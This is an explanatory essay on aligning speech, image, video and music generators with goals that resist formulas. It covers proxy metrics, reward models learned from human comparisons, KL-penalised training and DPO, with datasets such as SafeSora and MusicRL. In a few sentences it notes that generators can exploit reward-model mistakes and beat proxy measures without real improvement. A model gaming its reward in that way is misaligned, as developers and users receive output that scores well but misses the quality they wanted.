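# Training image, video and speech generators for goals that cannot be written as a formula

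## What these generators produce and why their goals resist a formula

Speech, image, video and music generators are machine-learning models that turn a prompt, usually text, into a recording, picture or clip. Their developers want the output to be realistic, safe, free of abuse and right for the occasion. Nobody has an equation for the last three qualities, so developers train and test generators against proxies, which are measurable signals that stand in for the qualities they want.

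Two recordings of "You did really well today" in the same voice can have opposite meanings. In one, the speaker means it kindly. In the other, the speaker drags out "really" and flattens the rest, so the praise sounds contemptuous. A tutoring app could play the kind recording to a child but should never play the contemptuous one. The recordings differ only in prosody, which is the pitch, rhythm, stress and pace of speech. Their transcripts are identical, so any test that takes only the words as input must return the same answer for both.

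A simple rule about pitch would not fix the test. *When Models Hear What They Expect* (2026), a paper on how models detect sarcasm, reports that studies of Cantonese speakers disagree about whether sarcasm raises or lowers the average pitch of the voice. Listeners hear the contempt easily, but it is hard to write down what they hear.

Yadavalli, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Prosody and Text Convey?*, trained some classifiers to detect sarcasm in television comedy lines from the transcript and others to detect it from the audio, then used the classifiers' errors to estimate how much information each channel carried. The audio carried more than ten times as much information about sarcasm as the text, and the same was true for emotion in podcast speech. For whether a sentence was a question, the ratio was only 2.4, since English word order already marks most questions. These ratios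 apply to single sentences, and earlier conversation would help a reader of the transcript. The text classifiers were also versions of GPT-2, a small and old language model. More context would not help distinguish the tutor's two recordings, though, because both have the same context.

Ba, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Content*, built a large dataset for the two-recordings problem. It holds 32,561 English clips, including 6,728 in which the words are harmless and only the delivery is toxic. Many of these clips are synthetic. A language model wrote inoffensive sentences, and a speech engine read them in the voices of menacing or suggestive characters. General audio models were bad at recognising when the toxicity came from the delivery. On a 0–100 score that penalises both misses and false alarms, Gemini-2.5-Flash reached about 20 and GPT-4o Audio less than 1, while a detector that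 Ba and colleagues had trained on the same dataset reached 83. Newer models have since replaced both general ones, and a detector has an advantage on clips made the same way as its training data. The dataset also classes sarcasm as toxic, which a comedy writer would dispute, and no measurement can settle that disagreement.

Sound effects may contain no words. *TTA-Bench* (2025), a set of tests for models that turn text into general audio, defines toxicity as sound that expresses aggression, discomfort or socially inappropriate behaviour, even without explicit language. The definition is reasonable, but a person has to apply it, because "socially inappropriate" is not a property of a waveform.

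### Two ways to build a generator

A prompt leaves most of the output open. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (King, 2026) gives the example of "I like apples", in which a speaker can stress any one of the three words. A system that learned the average of the three readings would say the sentence in a way no person does. Modern systems instead sample at random from the readings they have learned, which makes their output unpredictable, so a developer who hears one good reading has learned rather little about the next.

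There are two main ways to do the sampling. The first was developed for text and later applied to speech. A language model writes by predicting the next token, a word or fragment of a word, from the tokens before it. To apply this to sound, developers first convert the sound into tokens with an audio codec. In the usual design, described in *Rethinking Speech Codecs* (2026), an encoder compresses the waveform into a short series of vectors, a quantiser replaces each vector with an entry from a fixed numbered list called a codebook, and a decoder rebuilds the waveform from the entry numbers. AudioLM showed that a model could continue a stretch of speech by predicting such tokens, and VALL-E then applied the same approach to text-to-speech, which let it copy an unfamiliar voice from a sample (*Language-Statistical Analysis of Neural Audio Codec Tokens*, 2026).

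Audio8-TTS, a small voice-cloning model that Cai, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in *Training a Compact, Strong, and Realistic Text-to-Speech Model*, shows the scale involved. Its codec cuts speech into 21.5 frames a second and describes each frame with ten codes, each from a codebook of 4,096 entries. Ten seconds of speech thus become 215 frames, or 2,150 numbers. One branch of the model works through the frames in order and predicts the first code of each, and a smaller branch fills in the other nine. The basic training loss for a token generator is

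$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{token}} = -\sum_i \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i}, c),$$

where $c$ is the prompt, $x_i$ is the token that actually came next in the training recording, $x_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before it, and $p_\theta$ is the probability the generator gave it. The loss falls as the generator puts more probability on what the recorded speaker really did.

The other way came from images. A diffusion model learns to undo noise. During training, a fixed procedure adds random noise to a picture step by step, and the model learns to reverse the steps; to generate, it starts from pure noise and cleans it up over many steps. Liu, Shao and colleagues (2024, revised 2026), in *Alignment of Diffusion Models*, list images, video, audio and music among its uses. Flow matching is a close relative with simpler mathematics, which *Improving Text-to-Image Generation with Intrinsic Self-Confidence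 Rewards* (2026) sets out compactly. Take a training image $x_0$ and a sample of noise $x_1$, and draw a straight line between them:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1, \qquad v^* = x_1 - x_0.$$

The generator receives the mixture $x_t$, the time $t$ and any prompt, and is trained to predict the velocity $v^*$, with squared error as the loss. For a single pixel with a clean value of 0.8 and a noise value of −0.4, the halfway mixture is 0.2 and the correct velocity is −1.2. Subtracting that velocity from the noise value recovers 0.8. After training there is no clean image from which to compute the velocity, so the generator starts from fresh noise and follows its own predicted velocities backwards, in small steps, to a new image that depends on the starting noise.

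Some systems combine the two designs. King notes that in speech systems, diffusion and flow are nearly always one component among several, often the one that generates the spectrogram, a picture of the sound's frequencies over time.

### Why imitation carries unwanted content over

Both losses measure how well the generator matches its training examples, and neither contains a term for whether an example is worth matching. A recording of someone speaking contemptuously counts as much as one of someone speaking kindly. If the training data contain abuse, a generator that can produce abuse fits the data better than one that cannot.

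LAION-5B, the web-scale collection of captioned images used to train Stable Diffusion, included hateful material, misogynistic stereotypes and images of child sexual abuse, as *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) recounts. Cleaned versions followed, but Stable Diffusion 1.5 had already been trained on an earlier one and stayed in wide use. Google trained its image generator Imagen partly on LAION-400M, an earlier collection in which an outside audit had found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes. *Into the LAIONs Den* (2023) quotes Google's researchers, who cited the audit when they judged Imagen unsuitable for public use at that time.

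None of this shows how much the bad examples matter, because commercial generators differ in too many ways at once. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled experiment. They trained the same image generator repeatedly, changing only the make-up of the training set, and had each model produce 10,000 images. Nine in ten prompts were adversarial, meaning they were written to draw out unsafe content.

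| Unsafe images in the training set | Generated images judged unsafe |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

So imitation matters, and small amounts of bad data have a large effect. Surprisingly, though, the generator in the top row, whose training set had passed a safety filter, still produced unsafe images for about one prompt in six. When Friedrich and colleagues discarded every image that any of four safety classifiers had flagged, the figure fell only to 13.6%. Their explanation is that the generator can combine harmless parts into a harmful whole. On ordinary prompts, every version produced about 1% unsafe images whatever its training data, so a developer who tested only ordinary prompts would have seen no difference between them.

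### What the usual measures capture

Speech and image researchers have standard measures, each for a specific purpose. The speech measures are worth applying to the tutor's two recordings.

Word error rate checks whether the speech contains the right words. A speech recogniser transcribes the recording, and a program compares the transcript with the intended text:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N},$$

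where $S$, $D$ and $I$ count the substituted, missing and added words and $N$ is the length of the text. If the recogniser hears "You did really swell today", that is one error in five words, or 20%. The kind and the contemptuous recordings can both score a perfect zero. Even on its own ground the measure has faults, which Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) set out in *Position: Towards Responsible Evaluation for Text-to-Speech*. Some of the errors belong to the recogniser, and every word counts the same, whether or not the message depends on it.

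Speaker similarity measures how closely the generated voice matches the intended one. A network trained to verify speakers' identities turns the generated speech and a reference sample into vectors, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them. King points out that such networks rely on low-level traces of the speaker's vocal tract and generally miss accent and personal habits of prosody. The tutor's two recordings are in the same voice, so there is little reason to expect the score to separate them. Cai and colleagues call word error rate and speaker similarity narrow proxies because a system can do well on both and still sound synthetic.

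Fréchet audio distance moves from single clips to collections. A network turns every real and every generated clip into a vector, and the measure compares the two clouds of vectors by their means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$:

$$\text{FAD} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right).$$

Here $r$ marks the real clips and $g$ the generated ones. Image researchers call the same formula the Fréchet inception distance. The distance rises when a generator's output is distorted or lacks variety. It can't be used to judge an individual clip, and a generator scores best by matching the real collection, whatever that collection contains.

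The CLIP score measures how well an image matches its prompt. CLIP is a model that places images and captions in one shared space of vectors, and the score is again a cosine. CLAP does the same for sound. An image that closely matches a hateful prompt can score well. Dataset builders have also used CLIP scores to filter web data, and *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) describes earlier work that gave hypothetical cases in which racist or misogynist captions would pass the filter while benign descriptions of the image would fail.

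In an experiment by Friedrich and colleagues, removing unsafe training images made no measurable difference to the Fréchet inception distance, the CLIP score or ImageReward, a learned estimate of which images people prefer. They reasonably present this as evidence that filtering does not reduce quality. It also means that a team tracking only those three metrics could not have told its safer generator from its less safe one.

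The remaining option is to ask people. For a mean opinion score, listeners rate recordings from 1 to 5, typically for naturalness, and researchers average the ratings. This captures human perception, but naturalness is the wrong quality to measure here, since contempt can sound entirely natural. The score is also becoming less useful for comparing systems. Yang and colleagues report that the best systems now score so close together near the top of the scale that listeners' biases and moods can swamp the remaining differences. King, who has led the annual Blizzard Challenge for speech synthesis since 2007, credits that competition with making the score standard and describes an emerging consensus that it is no longer fit for purpose.

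Listening tests are expensive, so researchers also train models to predict listeners' scores. The evidence on these predictors conflicts. *Iterate to Differentiate* (2026) found that automatic measures agreed only weakly with listeners when all the systems were strong, that predicted opinion scores did even worse, and that some systems matched or beat human recordings on the automatic measures. *CodecMOS-Accent* (2026), which tested codec-based speech in a range of English accents, found a correlation of 0.96 between one such predictor and listeners' ratings of naturalness, while word error rate tracked the ratings much less well. Both results may be right if a predictor works while systems still make the sort of mistakes it learned from, but stops working once those mistakes are gone. *Preference-Based Learning in Audio Applications* (Broukhim, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a review of the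 field, found similar inconsistency. Word error rate moved with listeners' judgements in two speech studies, but the relation was unclear in another. In a music study, the automatic score for matching the prompt fell as listeners' ratings rose.

### Turning comparisons into a score

When people can hear the difference between the two recordings but cannot write it down, researchers can ask them which one is better and fit a formula to their answers. This method was developed in detail for text, and the same mathematics is now used for other modalities (kinds of input or output, such as speech or video). Winata, Zhao and colleagues survey these uses as one family of methods in *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*. Most of the research is still on text. Liu and colleagues counted alignment studies in January 2026 and found that 93.5% were on language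 models and 6.5% on diffusion models. Of the roughly 500 papers that Broukhim and colleagues reviewed, 30 applied preference learning to audio.

The raw material is the preference pair: two outputs for the same prompt, with a label saying which one a person judged better. The Bradley–Terry formula connects such choices to scores. It gives each output $x$ a score $r(x)$ and sets the chance that a person prefers $A$ to $B$ at

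$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}.$$

If the kind recording scores 1.2 and the contemptuous one 0.2, the difference is 1, and the formula gives a 73% chance that a listener prefers the kind one. Scores of 11.2 and 10.2 would give the same 73%, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with another.

A reward model is a network that learns these scores from preference pairs. Its training loss is $-\log \sigma(r(x^w) - r(x^l))$, where $x^w$ is the output the person chose and $x^l$ is the one they rejected. With the scores above, the loss is 0.31 if the listener chose the kind recording and 1.31 if they chose the other. Training adjusts the network to make large losses rarer. For speech, the network can take the audio itself as input, so it can detect differences that a test on the transcript must miss.

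The formula assumes that every output can be placed on a single scale. If $A$ beats $B$ 73% of the time and $B$ beats $C$ 73% of the time, the formula implies that $A$ beats $C$ 88% of the time, whether or not real listeners behave that way. The 73% could also mean either that every listener wavers or that 73% are certain $A$ is better and the other 27% are equally certain $B$ is better.

Once there is a reward model, the developer can train the generator to score well on it. Doing only that would be reckless, because a reward model is reliable at most for outputs like those it learned from. The standard objective therefore subtracts a KL penalty, a term that keeps the generator's outputs close to those of its starting version:

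$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid c)}\big[r(c,x)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid c) \,\Vert\, p_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid c)\big).$$

The first term is the expected reward over the generator's own outputs for prompt $c$. In the second term, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting version of the generator, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(p_\theta / p_{\text{ref}})$ over those same outputs. The divergence is zero when the generator has not changed from its starting version, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from it.

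For a fixed reward, the best possible generator under this objective has a simple form:

$$p^*(x \mid c) = \frac{1}{Z(c)}\; p_{\text{ref}}(x \mid c)\; e^{r(c,x)/\beta},$$

where $Z(c)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. Say the starting generator reads the tutor's sentence kindly half the time and contemptuously half the time, with the scores as before. At $\beta = 1$ the best generator reads it kindly 73% of the time. Always reading it kindly would earn more reward, but the penalty would more than cancel the gain. At $\beta = 0.5$ the share of kind readings is 88%, and at $\beta = 0.1$ only about one reading in 22,000 is contemptuous. It is never zero, however. With finite scores, any output that the starting generator could produce keeps some probability after training, so this method makes unwanted output rarer and does not take it away. And a small $\beta$ brings a danger of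 its own, that the generator learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, reaches the same target without a separate reward model. Rearranging the last formula gives the reward in terms of the generator:

$$r(c,x) = \beta \log \frac{p^*(x \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x \mid c)} + \beta \log Z(c).$$

Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards, and $Z(c)$ is the same for both outputs because they answer the same prompt. It cancels. Putting the trained generator $p_\theta$ in place of $p^*$ leaves a loss that a developer can compute directly from preference pairs:

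$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(x^w \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^w \mid c)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(x^l \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^l \mid c)}\right)\right].$$

At the start of training both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If, at $\beta = 1$, the chosen text becomes twice as likely and the rejected text half as likely, the loss drops to 0.22. It also drops to 0.22 if the chosen text becomes half as likely and the rejected text an eighth as likely, with the lost probability going to outputs nobody has compared. Liu and colleagues also list overfitting to a fixed set of comparisons among the method's known weaknesses. A language model's probability for a passage is easy to compute because it is the product of the model's next-token probabilities. Diffusion models don't have such a product for a finished image, so researchers had to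 adapt the loss before using it on them.

Learning the goal from people in this way is one of four approaches that developers now use, often together. The second is to write the standard down as a content policy and have a judge model, which is a general model given written instructions, assess each output against it. The third is to remove unwanted content from the generator itself, by filtering its training data or editing the trained model. The fourth is to leave the generator alone and check its outputs in the product before anyone sees or hears them. The approaches differ on three questions. The first is whether methods and safety training built for text carry over to speech, images and video, where most of the problem may lie outside the words. The second is what happens to the quality people wanted when a developer optimises hard for a proxy of it. The third is whose judgement the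 tests measure, since some people disagree with the majority even when a test finds a 73% preference.

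## Learning the goal from human comparisons

People are poor at scoring quality on a fixed scale but much better at comparing two items, a pattern that Broukhim and colleagues report across many kinds of annotation. The usual explanation is that raters without a reference point compare each item with the last few anyway, so it is better for researchers to choose the reference. A listener who can't decide whether the kind reading of the tutor's sentence deserves a 3 or a 4 for warmth can still say it is warmer than the contemptuous one, and neither the listener nor the researcher has to define contempt.

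Scores learned from such choices can also track human taste where a standard measure fails. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, had nine image generators illustrate the same 100 captions and asked people which images they preferred. PickScore, a reward model the team had trained on people's choices, ranked the generators much as the people did, with a correlation of 0.92. The standard measure, the Fréchet inception distance, ranked them in nearly the reverse order, with a correlation of −0.90. One reason is that a common setting that makes a generator follow its prompt more strongly worsens the distance, although people usually like the results.

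### From prompts to a reward model

In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) built the first general-purpose reward model for images and published the full instructions they gave their raters. They picked 10,000 prompts on a wide range of topics from DiffusionDB, a public log of prompts people had typed into an image generator. For each prompt, they took four to nine images from the same log.

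An annotation company recruited the raters, who first had to pass a test of agreement with the researchers. They scored each image from 1 to 7 for its match with the prompt, its fidelity (which a unicorn with two horns lacks) and its overall quality. They also ticked boxes for problems such as sexual content, violence or the defamation of a group. Then they ranked the images from best to worst. Ranking collects preference pairs efficiently, since $k$ images without ties yield $k(k-1)/2$ pairs, or 36 for nine images. After two months the team had 136,892 pairs.

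Under the instructions, fidelity and harmlessness usually came before matching the prompt when the criteria conflicted, so a more toxic image ranked lower even if it followed the prompt more closely. However, an image that was only slightly less faithful or harmless could rank higher if it matched the prompt clearly better and its content was not sensitive. The raters' choices therefore partly reflect a short content policy that the researchers wrote, as well as the raters' own taste.

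By contrast, Kirstain and colleagues gave people almost no guidance. Visitors to their web app typed their own prompts, saw two images and chose one or declared a tie, after which the app replaced the rejected image with a new one. The training set had 583,747 comparisons from 4,375 people. Because the users wrote the prompts themselves, they knew what they wanted, which a hired rater has to guess. But the comparisons don't show why users chose one image over another.

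Both datasets contain images from generators that are now old. Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, collected images from 16 generators and added high-quality photographs so that the comparisons would include something better than the generators could yet make. To qualify, raters had to agree with a panel of professional artists on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. Between 9 and 19 raters then judged each pair for aesthetics, match with the prompt and coherence. Together with choices that users of the Midjourney image service had made for themselves, this gave 1.17 million pairs. Of the rated pairs, the team trained only on those where confidence in the raters' verdict exceeded 95%, which keeps the labels clean but discards the pairs on which people disagree.

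To train a reward model, all three teams started from a network that already related pictures to text and adjusted it until its scores fitted the human choices. Ma and colleagues' model, also called HPSv3, predicts a mean and a spread for each image instead of a single score, so that it can represent uncertainty about close comparisons. This raised accuracy on held-out choices only slightly, from 76.3% to 76.9%. The starting network mattered far more, with accuracy at 63.5% when CLIP replaced a large vision-language model.

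Accuracy here is the share of held-out pairs for which the reward model gives the higher score to the image that people chose. Ma and colleagues compared the three models on all three test sets:

| Reward model | ImageReward test set | Pick-a-Pic test set | HPSv3 test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward (2023) | 65.1% | 61.1% | 58.6% |
| PickScore (2023) | 61.6% | 70.5% | 65.6% |
| HPSv3 (2025) | 66.8% | 72.8% | 76.9% |

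Guessing would score 50% on the outer columns and about 57% on the test set from Kirstain and colleagues, who gave half credit for ties. Each of the two older models does best on choices collected the same way as its training data. Both do worse on newer images than their original results would suggest, so a reward model needs new comparisons as generators improve.

Is 65% a bad score? That depends on how far people agree with one another, and two of Xu and colleagues' annotators agreed on only 65.3% of pairs. Let $p$ be the share of raters who prefer the more popular image in a pair. Two random raters then agree with probability

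$$p^2 + (1-p)^2,$$

while a perfect reward model, which always names the more popular image, matches a random rater with probability $p$. If $p$ is the same for every pair, 65.3% agreement means that $p$ is about 0.78, and a perfect model would score 78%. But if raters are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on all the others, a perfect model would score just 65.3%. So ImageReward might have been close to the limit or about 13 points short of it, and the agreement rate can't tell us which.

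Kirstain and colleagues call PickScore "superhuman" because it predicted users' preferences more accurately than human experts did, by 70.5% to 68.0%. The experts were friends and colleagues of the team, who had to guess from a prompt what strangers wanted. The result is a good argument for asking the users themselves, but it does not show that PickScore understands pictures better than people do.

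*Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) describes two ways to use a finished reward model. The first is to generate several outputs and keep the one with the highest score. Kirstain and colleagues found that raters preferred images chosen this way to the generator's ordinary output 71.4% of the time. The second is to train the generator on the scores, which requires separate algorithms. Researchers still use HPSv3 as a measure, for example in *Cosmos 3* (2026), but it already has a successor. For *HPSv3++* (2026), researchers trained one generator on HPSv3's scores and an otherwise identical one on the new model's scores, and 12 people preferred the second generator's images in 77.5% of comparisons.

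### Music, where people agree less

*MusicRL* (Cideron, Girgin and colleagues, 2024), from Google DeepMind, is the fullest test of the method on audio. The researchers put MusicLM, which generates music from a text description by predicting audio tokens, on a public website. Each prompt produced two 20-second clips, and the user could award a trophy to one of them. The researchers gave no instructions about what to listen for because they wanted people's overall taste. They kept only the choices of users who had played both clips, which left about 300,000 preference pairs.

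A reward model trained from scratch on these pairs did no better than chance. One that started from MusicLM's own weights predicted 60% of the held-out choices. When members of the team judged 156 of the pairs themselves, they also matched the users' choices 60% of the time. The comparable figure for text summaries is 73–77%. If the team's taste was typical of the users', a perfect model would predict between 60% and 72% of the choices, according to the earlier formula.

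The researchers also had two automatic rewards. The first measured how well the music matched the prompt, using MuLan, a model that places music and text in a shared vector space, as CLIP does for images and text. The second predicted the scores from 1 to 5 that raters gave when told to judge only the sound quality and ignore the music. The researchers trained three versions of the generator, and experienced listeners compared each with the original on 101 prompts.

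| Version | What the team trained it on | How often listeners preferred it to MusicLM |
|---|---|---|
| MusicRL-R | Prompt match and sound quality | 83% |
| MusicRL-U | Users' choices | 74% |
| MusicRL-RU | Prompt match and sound quality, then users' choices | 87% |

These percentages leave out ties. The combined version also beat MusicRL-R 66% of the time and MusicRL-U 62% of the time.

Training on 300,000 users' choices alone did no better than training on two automatic rewards. However, one of those rewards was learned from human ratings. The researchers also asked the final listeners to consider prompt match and sound quality along with overall appeal, which favoured the version trained on the automatic rewards. The combined version is better evidence for the value of the users' choices, because adding them improved a generator that already had the other two rewards.

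Cideron and colleagues then tried to find out what the users had been listening for. Users preferred the clip with the better MuLan score only 51.6% of the time, close to chance, and the clip with the better sound-quality score 53.3% of the time. Removing the prompt from the reward model's input made no real difference to its accuracy. Shortening the audio to between three and five seconds cut accuracy from 60% to 56%, so part of what people liked, which Cideron and colleagues call musicality, takes longer than that to hear. The users had written their own prompts or picked them from suggestions, yet whether the music matched the prompt hardly affected their choices, so an open question may not capture everything that matters.

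A later experiment casts some doubt on whether human labels are worth their cost. *MR-FlowDPO* (2025) collected 32,000 human-labelled pairs of music clips and found that training on them worked about as well as training on the same number of pairs labelled using several automatic scores. But it judged the results by automatic measures, including CLAP and the Fréchet audio distance, so it could not have detected any benefit of human labels that such measures miss.

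The MusicRL pairs remain private, but several open collections are now available. *TuneJury* (2026) combines four of them to train a music reward model. One of the four comes from *Benchmarking Music Generation Models and Metrics via Human Preference Studies* (Grötschla, Solak and colleagues, 2025), which gathered 15,000 comparisons from 2,500 people.

### How little of this work is on audio

MusicRL is one of the 30 audio studies that Broukhim and colleagues found among roughly 500 papers. Half of the 30 are about recognising or analysing emotion, and nine are about generating sound. The team published the review in November 2025 but ran its search on 19 March 2025, so it omits later work. It may also undercount speech studies. The final search terms included "audio", "music" and "acoustic" but not "speech", which had brought in too many irrelevant papers, and the team considered only the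 most-cited fifth of preprints. Larger collections of speech comparisons, such as SpeechJudge, have appeared since the search.

The review is more useful for explaining why the usual measures agree with listeners in some studies but not in others. The speaker similarity measure correlated with listeners' judgements when researchers asked about naturalness and faithfulness, but not when they asked about expressiveness and similarity. Broukhim and colleagues conclude that agreement may depend more on which aspect of quality people are judging than on the measure. A lower word error rate is also not always better. One speech system sounded most natural when its error rate was close to that of human speakers, and pushing the rate lower made the speech slow and over-pronounced.

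If that is right, a study can show only that a measure agreed with listeners' answers to a particular question, not that it agrees with listeners in general. The same limit applies to reward models.

### Asking about harm

Most of the questions put to raters so far have been about appeal. HPSv3's raters judged aesthetics, prompt match and coherence, and training a generator on their answers doesn't specifically discourage a contemptuous tone or its visual equivalent. More data of the same kind doesn't help. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a reward model trained on around five million public votes about images from more than 100 generators. According to the paper, the model captures overall preference, including visual quality, composition and aesthetics, and the researchers had to add separate rewards even for following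 the prompt.

Some teams also keep harmful material out of their comparisons. Kirstain and colleagues blocked prompts that contained listed phrases and banned users who generated explicit content. A reward model trained on the remaining comparisons has few examples of people rejecting an image because it was harmful. Xu and colleagues told raters to mark toxic images down, but this rule can't have affected many comparisons. The raters found distorted bodies in about 21% of the images, no other problem in more than about 3%, and no image that demeaned a protected group.

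A single question also hides how people trade one quality against another. Imagine that recording A of the tutor's sentence is lifelike but contemptuous, and recording B is kind but slightly robotic. Let $q$ be quality, $h$ harm and $\lambda$ the weight that a given rater puts on harm. In the Bradley–Terry formula, the chance that this rater prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big((q_A - q_B) - \lambda\,(h_A - h_B)\big).$$

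If A is one point better on quality and one point worse on harm, a rater who weights harm at $\lambda = 0.5$ picks A 62% of the time, and a rater who weights it at $\lambda = 2$ picks A 27% of the time. The label records only the choice, so a reward model trained on such labels learns some blend of the raters' weights. A developer who later wants a stricter version for children cannot increase $\lambda$.

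The remedy is to ask raters about helpfulness and safety separately. *SafeSora* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2024) did this for video, with 14,711 prompts, nearly half of which might lead to harmful content, and 51,691 pairs of videos. Raters first compared the two videos in each pair on how well they followed the instruction, how correct and informative they were, and how they looked, then said which was more helpful overall. Separately, they checked each video against 12 kinds of harm, such as child abuse, gore and racial discrimination, and said which of the two was safer. They always judged a video together with its prompt, because a clip that looks innocent alone can be harmful as an answer to a particular request.

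On the potentially harmful prompts, 53.39% of the judgements about helpfulness contradicted the judgements about harmlessness. In those cases, a single judgement of which video was better would have had to override one of the two. The conflict is sharper for video than for text because a language model can decline a request and explain why, which is safe and somewhat useful, while a video generator has no obvious way to refuse. When Dai and colleagues gave four open generators 300 prompts designed to elicit harmful videos, most of the harmless videos were harmless because the generator had failed to follow the prompt.

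The team trained a separate reward model on each question. The helpfulness model matched raters 65.29% of the time and the harmlessness model 72.41%. People's judgements of safety were, if anything, easier to predict, which is some evidence that a model can learn them. Some of the difference may come from data cleaning, because the team discarded cases in which a rater had tagged one video as harmful and then called it the safer of the two. When the team fine-tuned a generator on a weighted sum of the two models' scores, its videos became clearly more helpful but not much more harmless.

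Harmlessness comparisons also have a weakness that comparisons of beauty do not. One video wins even if both are vile, so a developer who wants to know whether a video is acceptable needs an absolute judgement. The 12 harm categories provide one, and raters put 23.71% of the videos in at least one category.

Preference data can measure more than attractiveness if researchers ask raters different questions from the ones they have mostly asked. *Omni-Reward* (2025) describes a test set, covering images, video and audio among other things, in which every pair of outputs has a written criterion and a label showing which output is better by that criterion. For *DyCoRM* (2026), raters settle on criteria for a prompt and compare two images under each one before giving an overall verdict. A team working on the tutoring app could play raters both recordings and ask which sounds more natural and, separately,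 which is kinder to a child.

Whoever writes those questions has to decide which harms to ask about, and the raters' answers will vary with their background. Xu and colleagues' raters, for instance, asked whether a nude counted as sexual content, and were told that nudity was allowed in artworks but not in images of real people. For speech, it also matters what raters are judging. The developers of Step-Audio, a speech system in Broukhim and colleagues' review, asked people to rate its responses for safety as well as naturalness, but the review classes those ratings as comparisons of text.

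## Training generators on preference scores, from text to images and sound

A reward model only scores outputs, so to make the tutor's voice kinder, a developer still has to adjust the generator to make kind readings more likely and contemptuous ones less likely. The text methods do this using $p_\theta(x \mid c)$, the probability that the generator produces output $x$ for prompt $c$. Models that predict tokens provide this probability directly, but diffusion models do not, so most of the work of adapting these methods to images has gone into finding a replacement for it.

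The preference pair, the reward model's loss and the KL penalty carry over unchanged because none of them depends on the output being text. Training on fresh samples gets harder, though. Cai and colleagues point out that a speech system has to synthesise each sample before anything can score it.

### Speech models that predict tokens

Once a codec has turned a recording into tokens, the recording's log-probability is the sum of its next-token log-probabilities, as it is for a sentence, and a developer can use this sum directly in the DPO loss. Collecting preference pairs is harder, because people can't compare recordings by reading their tokens, and listening to thousands of clips is slow.

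Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *SpeechAlign*, needed almost no human listening. Their system uses one model to write the first code of each frame and a second to fill in the other seven. The second model was trained on first codes from real recordings, but in use it receives first codes generated by the first model. This mismatch raised the word error rate of the finished speech from 5.9% with real first codes to 7.2% with generated ones.

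The team took 50,000 recorded sentences and assumed that the real codes were always better than the generated codes for the same text. As a check, they turned 100 of these pairs back into sound. Listeners preferred the real codes 71% of the time and the generated codes 8% of the time, and the rest were ties. The team then trained the first model with the DPO loss, used the improved model to produce new rejected examples, and repeated the cycle. Over three rounds, the word error rate fell from 7.2% to 6.0%, and speaker similarity rose from 0.87 to 0.90. Ordinary training on the same real codes raised the error rate to 8.0%, so the improvement depended on the rejected examples.

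In *Preference Alignment Improves Language Model-Based TTS*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) also used the DPO loss unchanged, but on a larger generator trained on 55,000 hours of English speech. They had it read each text ten times and ranked the readings by word error rate, speaker similarity and a predicted opinion score. They used the best fifth as chosen examples and the worst fifth as rejected ones.

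| Measure | Before DPO | After DPO | Human recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word error rate | 4.5% | 3.0% | 1.8% |
| Speaker similarity | 0.635 | 0.667 | 0.625 |
| Predicted opinion score | 3.80 | 4.23 | 4.08 |

The average error rate for the worst of the ten readings also fell, from 13.5% to 8.8%, which matters for a product that plays only one reading. But the generator now scores above real people on two of the three measures used to pick its training pairs, which is a reason to be suspicious of those measures.

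Tian and colleagues also tried real recordings as the chosen examples, which gave consistently worse results than pairs of generated readings. After only 20 updates, the generator's implied reward favoured the real recording in 99.9% of pairs. Real and generated tokens apparently differ in some way that is very easy to detect, so the generator could lower the loss without learning much about speaking well.

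This seems to conflict with the results of Zhang and colleagues, who used real codes and got better speech. One possible explanation is that moving the first stage's output closer to real codes repaired the mismatch between their system's two stages. A system without that mismatch would improve less.

A more recent study, *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (Vu, Zhao and Wang, 2026), supports the pessimistic view of real recordings. It trained CosyVoice, a speech generator with 300 million parameters, to prefer real recordings to its own readings. DPO raised the word error rate from 3.87% to 4.59% with $\beta = 0.1$, and to 29.78% with $\beta = 0.01$. Tian and colleagues had found 0.01 to be the best of the three values they tried, though with generated pairs and a different model. A developer therefore can't assume that a setting that works for one speech system will work for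 another.

Vu and colleagues also found that at $\beta = 0.1$, the log-probability of the real recordings fell by 0.348 per token on average, which makes a typical token about 29% less likely. None of the real recordings they checked became more likely. This is the weakness of DPO described earlier, that its loss can fall while both outputs become less likely. Two alternative losses, APO-zero and NCA, treat the chosen and rejected outputs separately. The error rate with these losses stayed between 3.67% and 3.77% at both settings.

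The recordings had also lost some of their advantage before training, because passing them through the generator's token system left the real speech hardly more intelligible than the generator's. Vu and colleagues also tried a gentler method, in which the chosen example begins with tokens from the better speaker and continues with the generator's own. This sometimes repaired the damage from direct training, but it did not reliably improve on the original generator.

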